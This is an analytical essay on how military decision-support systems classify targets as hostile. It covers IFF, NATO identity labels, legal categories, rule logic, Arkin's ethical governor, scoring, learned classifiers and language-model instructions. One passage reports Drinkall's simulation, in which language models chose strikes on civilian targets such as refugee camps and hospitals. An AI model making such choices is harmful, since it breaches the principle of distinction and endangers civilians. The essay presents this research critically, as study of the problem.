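# Rule-based classification of hostile targets in automated decision-support systems

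## What these systems do and what "hostile" means

Armed forces watch more aircraft, vessels, vehicles, buildings and people than their staff can examine one at a time, so they use decision-support systems. A decision-support system is software that sorts, labels or ranks possible targets for a person, who then decides what to do. Part of the sorting may follow a hostility rule, which is one or more written conditions under which something counts as hostile. For example, an invented "harbour rule" classifies a vessel as hostile if it is fast, is inbound and has not answered an identification query.

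Rules of this sort predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when developers relied heavily on complex decision trees, or sets of branching questions, and gradually built more expert knowledge into them. Developers have since shifted towards models trained on large amounts of data, for instance to pick out tanks or aircraft in a sensor feed, but written rules are still in use. Palantir, an American software company, claims that users of its MetaConstellation platform can define their own rule-based triggers and receive a notice when incoming data satisfy one. In such a system, a trained model may identify a shape as a boat, and a rule that somebody wrote then turns that identification into an alert.

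### From detection to decision

Take a boat that comes round a headland at first light. The harbour radar picks up an echo. An operator can do little with one echo, so software joins successive echoes into a track, the system's continuing record of one detected object. *AAP 06* (2019), NATO's glossary of military terms, describes a tactical track as the representation of a moving object by its position, course, velocity and general characteristics, usually with information from several sources. (The joining is already guesswork, if of a respectable kind. When two boats pass close together, the software can attach one boat's history to the other.)

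The system next has to determine whose boat it is. One tool for this is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly craft's equipment answers automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that a craft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a fishing boat has no such equipment and a friendly vessel's may be broken or switched off. In practice, IFF does not separate foes from the other craft that fail to answer.

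The system then combines the available data (the IFF result, speed, heading and perhaps a camera image) and gives the track an identity label. Under the harbour rule, a boat that is fast, inbound and silent is labelled "hostile". A decision-support system only displays this label, as a changed symbol on an officer's screen, and the officer decides whether to hail the boat, send a patrol to look, fire or wait. Rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against whom units may use force, limit that choice.

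The officer may have minutes, but buildings and other fixed targets usually go through a slower process. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) sets out NATO's procedure for planned attacks. Staff find a candidate, describe it and its function, and check how accurate and current the intelligence is. A formal review then determines whether the candidate is a lawful military objective and, separately, whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement. The candidate then goes on a target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list. Before firing, the crew must still confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list, which NATO calls positive identification. For unplanned targets, forces apply the same criteria in a shorter, less formal process.

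On this account, target selection narrows the candidates over many steps, and Sari argues that a machine could in principle take over any of these steps. A system may therefore label a target "hostile" early, as a reason to look more closely, or late, shortly before someone fires. A wrong label wastes a few hours of an analyst's time if it comes early, but may lead to someone's death if it comes late.

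### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system carries out the last part of the sequence without a human. The US Department of Defense's definition, which Sari quotes, covers any weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage (apply force to) targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same test. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describes such a weapon as striking when its sensor readings match a target profile. A target profile is the pattern of data that a system takes to represent a target, such as a shape, a radar signature, or a speed and direction. Both a simple landmine and Phalanx, the US Navy's radar-guided gun, meet that standard. Phalanx searches, tracks, evaluates threats and fires with no operator input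 during the engagement.

Decision support stops short of this, because at least one human decision always comes between its output and physical force. Sari concedes that the significance of that decision varies a good deal. Some systems inform a choice that the operator is still free to make, while others may reduce the operator's role to confirming the output. A system still meets the definition if the operator has only five seconds to press a "confirm" button.

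The distinction still matters because it determines what a person can judge. The user of a decision-support system can look at the individual target. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon approves a category, such as boats of a certain appearance in a given area until noon, and will probably not know which boat sets it off. The ICRC holds that users of autonomous weapons must therefore assess in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful. Sari disagrees about the timing because he reads the legal duty to verify a target as applying to the actual person or object under attack, which means nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon.

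A badly drawn rule is a problem on either view. A target profile is in effect a hostility rule that also triggers the use of force. If the harbour rule picks out the wrong boats, it picks out the same ones in both kinds of system, but the systems differ in whether anyone has a chance to notice the mistake.

Both kinds are in use now. Among decision-support systems, Sari names three:

- Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, applies computer vision to video, satellite images and other intelligence in order to detect, classify and track objects.
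- Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel") reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data before it raises an alert, for example to check that a flagged telephone number sits at a particular address. This account rests partly on press reports from 2023.
- Lattice, from the American company Anduril, merges data from many sensors into a common picture of what is where.

In his assessment, none of them automates the whole selection of a target. Wood and colleagues add that Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, has offered its services to Ukraine. They also warn that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without much scrutiny. Because of secrecy, Wood and colleagues had to extrapolate about some systems themselves, so outsiders have only patchy knowledge of what these products do in the field. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles,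 radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present, but that both limits are loosening.

### The identity labels

A track is more useful if one ship can pass it to another without a long explanation, which requires both crews to use the same vocabulary. NATO (2005) set out standard identities for this purpose in an agreement that a newer edition has since replaced.

| Label | What it conveys about the track |
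|---|---|
| Friend | It belongs to a friendly nation, faction or group |
| Assumed friend | It is probably a friend |
| Neutral | It neither supports nor opposes friendly forces |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated it but has not identified it |
| Suspect | It is potentially a threat |
| Hostile | It is a threat |

The scale begins with whose side a thing is on and ends with how dangerous it is. *AAP 06* defines a friend by the side it belongs to, but its entry for "hostile" covers anything whose characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces, and does not mention belonging to an enemy. A track can therefore be labelled hostile because of what it did or where it came from, and the label does not record which.

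According to the same entry, designation as hostile "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage". Permission to fire comes from the rules of engagement. The label still matters, though, because the glossary describes identification as a process meant to support real-time decisions, including weapons engagement.

### Status, conduct and label

"Hostile" can describe status, conduct or a database label. Something is hostile by status if it belongs to an enemy force, so an enemy patrol boat is hostile even at anchor with its crew asleep. Someone is hostile by conduct if they are attacking or about to attack. This can be true of a person with no tie to any enemy force, and it stops being true when the attack stops. The label is a database field that holds the value "hostile". A harmless boat can carry this label because the label is a fact about the record.

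Official vocabularies contain all of these meanings. A US list, the *Multiservice Tactical Brevity Codes*, defines "hostile" as the radio word for a contact that someone has positively identified as enemy under the theatre's rules of engagement. This is close to a definition by status. NATO's definition by threat is closer to conduct. *AAP 06* also has a separate entry for a "hostile track", meaning one that counts as a threat under established criteria, so that classification depends entirely on the criteria. An American pilot and a NATO radar operator could therefore use the same word to report different findings.

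A label based on conduct can be misread as a claim about status. Suppose a fishing boat with a dead radio hurries into port ahead of a storm. The system's sensors correctly detect that it is fast, inbound and silent, so the system applies the harbour rule and records the track as "hostile". That label rests on thin evidence about conduct. A data link sends the record to a second ship without the reasons for the label, and an officer there takes "hostile" to mean "enemy vessel", a claim about status that nobody had made before. The next morning, the boat is at the quay. A planner who believes it is an enemy vessel has no reason to wait for it to do anything.

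Screen design can make it easier to overlook that a track labelled hostile may be civilian. *MIL-STD-2525C*, a superseded edition of the US standard for military map symbols, let designers fill civilian symbols with purple so that viewers could tell them from military ones at a glance. This option applied to every identity except suspect and hostile, which had to stay red. An icon inside the frame could still show a merchant ship, but the colour cue for "civilian" was missing from the two identities for which someone might be considering whether to fire.

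### The legal categories

None of the six labels is a legal category. The most important legal categories come from Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Many of its rules bind all states as customary law.

Combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical and religious personnel. They have the right to take part in the fighting, and the other side may attack them. A civilian is, roughly, anybody else, and a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Forces may not direct attacks at civilians "unless and for such time as" those civilians take a direct part in hostilities. This means acts that are themselves part of the fighting, such as planting a mine on a road the enemy uses, but not baking the army's bread. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution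 to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Being a combatant is mostly a matter of status, while direct participation is a matter of conduct and counts only while it lasts. The ICRC makes a similar distinction for objects, separating those that are military by nature, such as warships, from civilian objects that become military objectives only under particular conditions, such as a change of use. Status alone does not determine whether someone may be attacked, since a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack him.

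The ICRC concludes that these definitions need judgement in context and "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". That seems right, so a hostility rule can only be a proxy for a legal finding. Written rules can still be useful, because an officer with a minute to act will apply some crude test anyway, and other people can compare a written test with the finding it replaces.

### False positives and false negatives

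A false positive is a non-hostile thing that the system marks as hostile, and a false negative is a hostile thing that it fails to mark. At the harbour, a false positive may get a fishing crew killed, and a false negative may let an attacker through. Which errors a rule makes depends on the sense of "hostile" used to judge it.

| Boat | Enemy by status? | Attacking? | Label under the harbour rule |
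|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy attack craft, fast, inbound, silent | Yes | Yes | Hostile |
| Enemy patrol boat at anchor | Yes | No | Not hostile |
| Stolen launch that a lone bomber steers at the pier, fast and silent | No | Yes | Hostile |
| Fishing boat ahead of a storm, fast, inbound, radio dead | No | No | Hostile |

If "hostile" means enemy by status, the rule is right about one of the four boats. The patrol boat is a false negative, and the launch and the fishing boat are false positives. If it means attacking, the rule is right about three, and the fishing boat is the only mistake. The error rate changes with the definition even though the boats and the rule stay the same, so readers can't interpret it unless whoever reports it also says what the rule was supposed to detect. The database sense is no use for measuring errors, because checking the rule against its own labels would never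 show a mistake.

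## How a hostility rule is written

So far the harbour rule has been only a phrase about fast, inbound vessels that do not answer. A harbour officer would know roughly how to apply it, but it is too vague to run as software. It does not specify what speed counts as fast, how long a crew has to answer, whether the rule applies to the lifeboat, or what happens to the label once the boat has tied up. If the officer who wrote the phrase does not settle these points, a programmer will have to before the rule can run.

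### The parts of a rule

A complete hostility rule has seven parts.

| Part | What it settles | In the harbour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Everything to which the rule applies | Every vessel that the harbour radar tracks |
| Conditions | The features that the software checks | Fast, inbound, answered |
| Connectives | How the conditions combine | "And", "not" |
| Exceptions | Things that escape the label even though they meet the conditions | None yet |
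| Default | The label when information is missing or inconclusive | Nothing yet |
| Period of validity | How long the rule is in force, and how long a label stays on a track | Nothing yet |
| What the label permits | What the officer may do once the label appears | Nothing yet |

Each condition needs a measurable definition. "Fast" needs a minimum speed, such as 20 knots. "Inbound" needs a range of angles, because few boats point exactly at the harbour mouth. "Answered" needs a waiting time and a list of replies that count, so whoever writes the rule must decide whether a voice reply by radio counts the same as an automatic IFF reply.

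A rule's domain can change while its conditions stay the same. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) reviews systems that help operators defend ground sites against aircraft. In a typical system, one process maintains the tracks and their labels, and another ranks the tracks by threat. The ranking process usually receives only tracks labelled "unknown" or "hostile", depending on the rules of engagement that the operator has entered. Roux and van Vuuren call all the aircraft it receives "threats", so if the operator admits "unknown" tracks, an unidentified airliner would be a "threat" before the software had evaluated it.

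Adding an exception to a hostility rule is harder than it looks, because the exception is another condition and needs evidence like the others. A lifeboat, for example, may meet the rule's conditions because it is returning fast with a crew too busy to answer. If the rule's author adds "unless it is a lifeboat", the software needs some way to recognise a lifeboat from a radar echo in the dark.

NATO's glossary separates the label "hostile" from permission to fire, but someone still has to decide how the two connect. Roux and van Vuuren describe a five-level scale of automation taken from the human-factors researcher Endsley. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At the second, the computer suggests options. At the third, it recommends one and acts if the person agrees, and at the fourth, it acts unless the person objects. At the highest level, it acts alone. The same label can therefore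 lead to a line on a screen or to a launch, depending on the level. Decision support ends at the fourth level, because the машine can then act without an officer having decided anything, for example if the officer is looking at another display. Roux and van Vuuren report that South African doctrine for ground-based air defence requires an operator to send the engagement order by hand.

### The harbour rule as a formula

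With its conditions settled, the harbour rule fits on one line:

**For every vessel x, if Fast(x) and Inbound(x) and not Answered(x), then Hostile(x).**

Logicians write the same thing in symbols:

∀x ((Fast(x) ∧ Inbound(x) ∧ ¬Answered(x)) → Hostile(x))

Here x stands for any vessel in the domain, and Fast(x) is true or false of that vessel. ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then".

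"For every" is the easiest part of the formula to overlook and has the most effect, because it applies the rule to every vessel that meets the conditions. The author was probably picturing an attack craft, but the rule could also cover a pilot boat, a customs launch or a jet ski, as well as vessels that nobody had thought of when it was written.

The formula can also be read either as a claim about vessels at sea or as an instruction to software. The claim is false if even one fast, inbound, silent vessel is harmless, such as the fishing boat running ahead of a storm. The instruction can't be false, because the software makes the record "hostile" by writing that word in it.

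The arrow in the formula runs in one direction only, so the formula gives no label to a vessel that fails a condition, such as an enemy patrol boat lying at anchor. If the system marks that boat "not hostile", it is applying an additional rule ("and nothing else is hostile") that somebody programmed, perhaps without realizing it was a rule.

The choice between "and" and "or" can greatly change how many boats a rule marks. Suppose that 40 boats are out, of which 10 are fast, 16 are inbound and 25 are silent. If "and" joins the three conditions, the rule marks at most 10 boats, because every marked boat must be fast. If "or" joins them, it marks at least 25 and possibly all 40. Adding a condition with "and" never increases the number of marked boats, while adding one with "or" never reduces it. A narrower rule can also miss attackers, such as one who slows to 19 knots and so no longer counts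 as fast.

Ordinary language can leave it unclear how these words group. "Fast and inbound or silent" could mean (Fast and Inbound) or Silent, which marks all 25 silent boats, including any moored yacht with nobody aboard. It could also mean Fast and (Inbound or Silent), which marks at most 10. A formula needs brackets, so whoever writes it has to choose one of these meanings.

When a system holds several hostility rules, they also combine as an "or", because a vessel needs to meet only one of them to be labelled hostile. Ten officers could each write a careful, narrow rule and together label half the vessels in a harbour hostile, and none of them would see this by rereading their own rule.

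### What the conditions stand for

A harbour officer uses a boat's speed as a proxy for whether it is about to attack. The military literature calls this kind of assessment "threat evaluation", which means judging whether something intends harm and ranking the candidates by how dangerous they are. According to Roux and van Vuuren, evaluators typically use two criteria, capability (a craft's ability to do damage) and intent (the will to do it). *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017), a study for Australia's defence science organisation, adds proximity, which covers how near a craft will come and how soon it could strike.

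Hammond lists speed, heading and the response to an IFF query among the signs of intent. On his scheme, the harbour rule consists of three signs of intent and has no test of capability at all, so nothing in it checks whether the boat could hurt anybody. A rubber dinghy with a good outboard motor qualifies. (A bomber might well use a rubber dinghy, which would be a reason to leave capability out.)

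Intent is the harder of the two criteria to judge. Both reviews describe judgements about it as largely subjective, and Roux and van Vuuren repeat three reasons from earlier work why it is hard to infer: the evidence may be far apart in time and place, it may be of almost any kind, and nobody has a good model of how a person's intentions produce behaviour. Tracking a boat is easier in these respects, because its next position has to be near its last one, whereas the best evidence of a planned attack might be a telephone call from the week before. Roux and van Vuuren compare the work to a detective's and call it difficult to codify. If they are right, a short list of radar measurements will be a poor substitute for such a judgement, however well software combines them.

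Roux and van Vuuren note that developers usually keep the inner workings of finished systems secret. *Evaluating the Performance of TEWA Systems*, a doctoral thesis on software for threat evaluation and weapon allocation, says that forces already use many such systems, but that it is unclear how to evaluate them or their algorithms.

### Fixed conditions

The harbour rule belongs to the oldest form, in which each condition is either true or false and the conditions determine the label. Hammond reports that combat systems commonly use algorithms based on military doctrine, and that many of these rely on "if-then" rules. He illustrates the form with a hypothetical decision tree. If a craft fails to answer the IFF query, the next step is to identify its platform type. If it is military, the next step is to check whether its fire-control radar, which aims weapons, is on. Each answer leads to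 another check until the craft has a threat level.

Such rules are attractive because anyone can trace a label back to the answers that produced it. The rule's author can also list every combination of answers and check the label for each. The weakness, in Hammond's view, is that the rules treat uncertain inputs as certain. If a boat is travelling at 19 knots, one knot below the threshold, a small radar error can put its speed at 20 and cause the rule to label it hostile, with no sign that the case was close. Hammond concludes that such rules are unsatisfactory for anything beyond simple assessments in which the facts are known, and that they perform even worse with incomplete data.

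That judgment is fair about the measurements but a little harsh on the use of fixed conditions. A method that expresses doubt must still produce a label if an officer is to act on it, so it will also have a sharp cutoff somewhere. With fixed conditions, people can at least see where the cutoff is.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to turn the laws of war and rules of engagement into logic comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. His *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* proposes an architecture for armed robots, starting from the hypothesis that intelligent robots can behave more ethically in battle than people currently do. The US Army Research Office supported the work. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that much of the work used first-order predicate logic, the same kind of logic as the harbour formula above. He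 thought the logic did not have to be deep because the rules are often so explicit.

Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype of one component, the ethical governor. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out, and it can block the attack. It applies a set of constraints, each either a prohibition or an obligation. The prohibitions taken from the laws of war stay in long-term storage, and the design allows changes to them only with a special permission that requires two keys. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term storage.

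When the robot proposes to fire, the governor proceeds as follows:

1. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The threshold depends on the mission, and people set it beforehand.
2. It tests every active prohibition. If even one applies, the governor blocks the attack.
3. It tests the obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If none applies, it blocks the attack.
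4. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders and buildings. It blocks the attack if every combination breaks a prohibition or does too much harm for the importance of the target.

An attack requires every prohibition to be false and at least one obligation to be true. Adding a prohibition can therefore only reduce what the robot may attack, while adding an obligation can only expand it. The governor also fires only when there is a positive reason to, whereas the harbour rule counts a boat's failure to answer as evidence against it.

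The team tested the prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral at a cemetery inside the zone where the drone was allowed to attack. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark, found that a prohibition applied and blocked the strike. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy itself, and the obligation to engage convoys applied, so the governor searched for a release position. It found one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

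Those results show that software can apply constraints of this kind consistently, but not that it can identify targets correctly. The prohibition in the funeral scenario applies when the target has been identified and is near a cultural landmark, and another part of the robot supplies both facts. The developers call accurate identification a major assumption of their research. In both scenarios, the drone has correctly identified the soldiers or the convoy before the governor applies its constraints. If the drone had mistaken ordinary mourners for soldiers somewhere with no landmark nearby, the governor would have reasoned correctly from a false premise. Arkin's constraints limit how a robot may act against an enemy, but something like the harbour rule must determine who is an enemy.

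### Weighted scores with a cut-off

Another form of rule adds up evidence instead of requiring every condition to be met. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* describes a system that continuously assigns each aircraft a value for the threat it poses to the protected sites. A version for the harbour could, using invented numbers, give a vessel 3 points for being fast, 3 for being inbound and 2 for being silent. It would classify the vessel as hostile if the total reached the cut-off.

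| Cut-off | Vessels that reach it |
|---|---|
| 8 | Fast, inbound and silent: the original harbour rule |
| 6 | Every vessel that is fast and inbound, whether or not it answers |
| 5 | Every vessel with any two of the three features |
| 2 | Every vessel with at least one feature: the "or" version |

Raising the cut-off moves the rule from "or" towards "and", and lowering it does the reverse. The effect of lowering it from 8 to 6 is easy to underestimate. At 6, a friendly patrol boat that comes home fast and answers the query correctly is still classified as hostile, because its speed and heading alone score enough points. The rule therefore ignores the reply in such cases, even though nobody wrote it to do so. A weighted score lets strong evidence on one point make up for weak evidence on another. An author who doesn't want this for a particular feature has to take that feature out of the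 sum and make it a fixed condition. The choice of cut-off depends on how rare attackers are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

In *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026), a computer ranks threats by weighted criteria, including range, velocity, altitude, lethality and intent. The weights come from data generated by a set of fuzzy "if-then" rules. In a fuzzy rule, a condition can be partly true. For example, the boat at 19 knots might count as fast to degree 0.9. If it is also inbound to degree 0.8 and the rule multiplies the degrees, as in that study, the two conditions together hold to degree 0.72. This makes the cutoff at 20 knots gradual, but the weights still depend on rules that people wrote. Intent is hard to observe, so a person or another program must supply a number for it.

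Probabilities are a more principled kind of score. Hammond works through a small Bayesian network, a diagram of factors in which each factor has a probability that depends on others. His example assumes a 90% chance that a craft is capable of an attack. A capable craft has hostile intent with a probability of 70%, and an incapable one with a probability of 20%. The craft is certainly a threat if it has both capability and intent. With intent alone the chance is 20%, with capability alone it is 10%, and with neither it is zero. Adding up the possible routes gives

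P(threat) = (0.9 × 0.7 × 1.0) + (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2) + (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0) = 0.661

or about 66%. Nearly all of this comes from the first term, and so from the assumption that 70% of capable craft mean harm. If the figure were 30%, the same calculation would give about 34%. The network makes the consequences of an assumption about intent exact, but it can't supply the assumption. A cut-off also has to follow, since 66% is hostile if the line is at 60% and not if it is at 70%.

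Hammond prefers evidential networks, which can leave part of the belief unassigned. If an officer is 70% to 90% confident that an active fire-control radar means a launch, the method assigns 0.7 to "launch", 0.1 to "no launch" and 0.2 to "don't know". An ordinary Bayesian network has no separate value for "don't know", so it represents even odds and complete ignorance the same way. Evidential networks require considerably more mathematics, which makes the result harder for the officer to check.

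### Learned classifiers

A learned classifier still needs a hostility rule, even though nobody chooses a value such as 20 knots. Developers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and let a program adjust itself until its outputs match the labels. They then test it on examples it has not seen.

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) describes a program meant to predict whether an aircraft is attacking. The researchers used written rules to label their training examples "attacking" or "non-attacking", then trained a decision tree on six numbers from each example. Three of the numbers expressed how far the aircraft belonged to each of three threat levels, based on its known weapons, role and strategic intent. The other three were themselves based on rules about the geometry of air combat. The tree classified 93% of the test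 examples correctly.

The 93% figure measures how often the tree agreed with the written rules, not how often it correctly identified an attack, because the labels came from those same rules. If the rules wrongly labelled a fast-moving airliner "attacking", the tree would be marked correct for repeating the mistake. The labels and half of the inputs also appear to be based on the same combat geometry. If so, the tree was partly relearning a formula from the quantities used to calculate it, which makes 93% agreement less impressive than it sounds.

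Developers could also ask experienced officers to label the examples, but the officers would need instructions on what "attacking" means and a way to settle disagreements. Another option is to label each example by what the craft went on to do. This is the best option where such records exist, but attacks are rare, and someone must still define an attack, for example by deciding whether a warning shot counts. In all these cases, people also choose which examples to include, and therefore which kinds of situation the program is trained on. Most classifiers then produce a number, which needs a cut-off.

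A hostility rule is still needed when the classifier is learned from data. People still define "hostile" and set the domain and the cut-off, but they no longer have to write down how the observations lead to the label. This helps when the observation is a photograph, because nobody can write a list of conditions that captures what a patrol boat looks like from above.

When machine learning produces the rule, people lose the ability to read its conditions. In a 2019 policy note, Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, discusses target profiles built from proxies such as weight, heat shape and radar signature. He argues that if machine learning produced the profile, commanders may know what the system is supposed to hit without knowing which characteristics trigger it, so they can't judge what else might trigger it. Article 36 wants states to prohibit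 weapons of this kind, and also those whose profiles change after activation without a commander's approval.

The proposal concerns autonomous weapons. An officer with a decision-support system can still look at the boat, which weakens the argument for a ban but not the underlying complaint. An officer who sees a boat travelling at 19 knots labelled "hostile" can compare the boat with the harbour rule and find that the label must be a mistake. A learned classifier has no written rule to compare it with. A defender of classifiers could reply that being able to read the conditions gives false confidence, since the harbour rule's author could read every word of it and still forgot the fishing boat, and that tests on realistic examples are better evidence than reading. This reply is good if the test labels are independent of the rule, but in the aircraft study they were not.

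### Instructions in ordinary language

The newest rules are again written in ordinary language. An officer types an instruction such as "flag any boat that seems to be preparing an attack", and a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, processes it together with the track data. The officer no longer has to turn the phrase into a formula, so the model has to resolve the ambiguities that the officer would have resolved in writing one. It has to treat a boat at 19 knots as fast or not, and "fast and inbound or silent" as including a slow, silent boat or not. Its interpretation may change from one run to the next, and the officer may not learn what it was.

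Armed forces have shown serious interest in language models, though mostly for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists US programmes that use them or probably will. One is Thunderforge, in which Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are to provide draft operation plans and automated wargames. For some other entries, including an expansion of Project Maven, Drinkall infers the use of language models from the available documents.

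Drinkall also tested how such models choose targets. Each simulation was an air conflict between six fictional countries, all run by the same model, over 14 turns. Each turn, every country could take three actions from a menu of 30. Half of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets (an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city). He ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

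| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Mean civilian strikes per simulation | Mean dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Drinkall treats any strike on a purely civilian target as an apparent breach of the principle of distinction, the legal duty to direct attacks only at military objectives. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, so he counts them separately as a grey area. The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini. Civilian strikes did not vary significantly by region, although Gemini and Llama chose more dual-use targets in some regions than in others.

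Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three historical strikes of the same type. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. He warns that these values are only good for comparisons, since they don't account for factors like the time of day and whether anyone gave a warning.

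Six countries with three actions in each of 14 turns can take up to 252 actions, so Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4% of the possible total and Gemini's 0.90 about 0.4%. A simulation counts as a breach if any country makes such a choice even once, and a longer simulation would offer more chances. Both ways of counting are valid, but a commander would have reason to care about the risk over a whole crisis, where a choice that is rare on each occasion becomes likely.

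Several features of the design limit how far the results apply to real forces. Drinkall concedes that making half the options strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that he has no human players for comparison. He tested off-the-shelf models rather than versions adapted for military use. OpenAI, Google and Meta have since released newer models, and the rates he measured can't be assumed to hold for those.

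For hostility rules, though, the most important limit is that the models in the simulation did not have to identify anything. The menu option was labelled "refugee camp", so a model that chose it had not mistaken the camp for a barracks. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a model respects a category it has been given, and is a much weaker test of whether it can put a boat in the right one. The other kind of legal test that Drinkall describes, from Mavi and colleagues (2025), has a similar gap because it measured how often models refused unlawful targeting orders. A direct test of the fourth form would give a model the harbour rule in plain English and a few thousand tracks, some of them at 19 knots, and compare its labels with those of the formula and with what the boats turned out to be.

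## When the rule captures more or less than was meant

An officer who writes a rule classifying boats as hostile if they are "fast, inbound and silent" has certain boats in mind. Those boats are the rule's intended set. Its captured set is everything that meets the conditions. The two sets can easily differ because the boats actually at sea may not match the ones the officer had in mind.

A rule is over-inclusive if it captures something its author did not mean it to capture, and under-inclusive if it misses something its author did. If C is the captured set and I is the intended set, the over-inclusion is C \ I (whatever is in C but not in I) and the under-inclusion is I \ C. A rule fits perfectly only if both are empty. The same rule can make both errors, and they do not cancel out. For example, a rule meant to capture ten particular boats may capture ten different ones.

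These errors resemble false positives and false negatives, but they are defined by what the rule's author intended rather than by who is actually hostile. Suppose an officer wrongly believes that every speedboat on the coast belongs to the enemy and writes a rule that captures exactly the speedboats. The captured set then matches the intended set, but every holidaymaker in a speedboat is still a false positive. Comparing the two sets tests how well the officer drafted the rule, not whether the officer was right about who is hostile.

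### Landmines and target profiles

Richard Moyes drew this distinction for weapons in his 2019 note for Article 36, which compares a weapon's target profile with the set of things its designers intended it to hit. His main example is the landmine. Treaties define an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but a pressure plate detects only pressure. In a common design, the mine explodes when more than 10 kg presses on it, so a farmer, a goat or a tractor can set it off as well as an enemy soldier.

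In Moyes's illustration, an anti-vehicle mine needs a load of more than 150 kg to set it off. Its captured set is smaller than the 10 kg mine's and lies entirely inside it, because anything heavy enough to set off the 150 kg mine would also set off the 10 kg mine. The higher threshold excludes most people on foot, but it can't separate an army lorry from a school bus, since both weigh several tonnes. Moyes explains this by the sensor's "language", meaning that a weapon that senses only pressure can represent its target only as an amount of pressure. A system that recognises the sound of individual enemy ships might fit its intended set much more closely.

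The threshold also has legal consequences. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines, and diplomats have worried that some anti-vehicle mines have fuzes so sensitive that their target profiles are too close to those of anti-personnel mines. Moyes takes this as evidence that states can regulate target profiles directly.

The harm an over-inclusive profile does depends on what is nearby. Moyes imagines a commander who wants to attack enemy armour with a weapon that homes in on engine heat, and points out that the result depends on civilian traffic. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the weapon fires once and is equally likely to hit any vehicle in the area. If there are 4 armoured vehicles and 16 civilian cars, it has a 20% chance of hitting armour. If the civilian cars have left, the same weapon has a 100% chance. A test on armoured vehicles alone would not reveal the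 problem, and a commander told only that the weapon "targets armoured vehicles" would have no reason to look for cars.

Moyes calls a target profile "always only an approximation of intent" and observes that unintended results become more likely as a system encounters more objects, so the length of time it operates also matters. If each passing object independently has a 1% chance of matching the profile without being a target, the chance of at least one such match in 100 encounters is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

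### Why general rules fit badly

Legal philosophers have studied the same problem in ordinary rules. Frederick Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) observes that a rule addresses a class of events, whereas a command can address just one. The rule has a justification, but the class matches it only roughly. Legislators set the minimum driving age at 16 because they want responsible drivers, yet some 15-year-olds would drive responsibly and some 40-year-olds do not. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, admits bears and pigs.

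Schauer adds that larger categories are more likely both to include cases they shouldn't and to miss cases they should include. "Fast vessels" will cover more unexpected cases than "fast vessels of this hull type in the north channel this week". But even a carefully drafted rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may fail in circumstances its drafters could not have imagined.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave two reasons why a rule can capture more or less than was meant in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. People who make rules are relatively ignorant of fact, since they can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and their aims are relatively indeterminate. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule-maker has thought about cars, buses and motorcycles and has chosen quiet over their convenience.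 When a child arrives with an electric toy car, the rule-maker has not yet decided whether the quiet of the park matters more than the child's fun, so there is no earlier intention to consult.

The intended set does not always have a definite boundary. Suppose a boat carrying armed smugglers heads for the harbour. They would shoot at a patrol but have no interest in attacking the port. If the officer never considered such people, the officer's original intention does not settle whether they belong in the set, and somebody has to decide.

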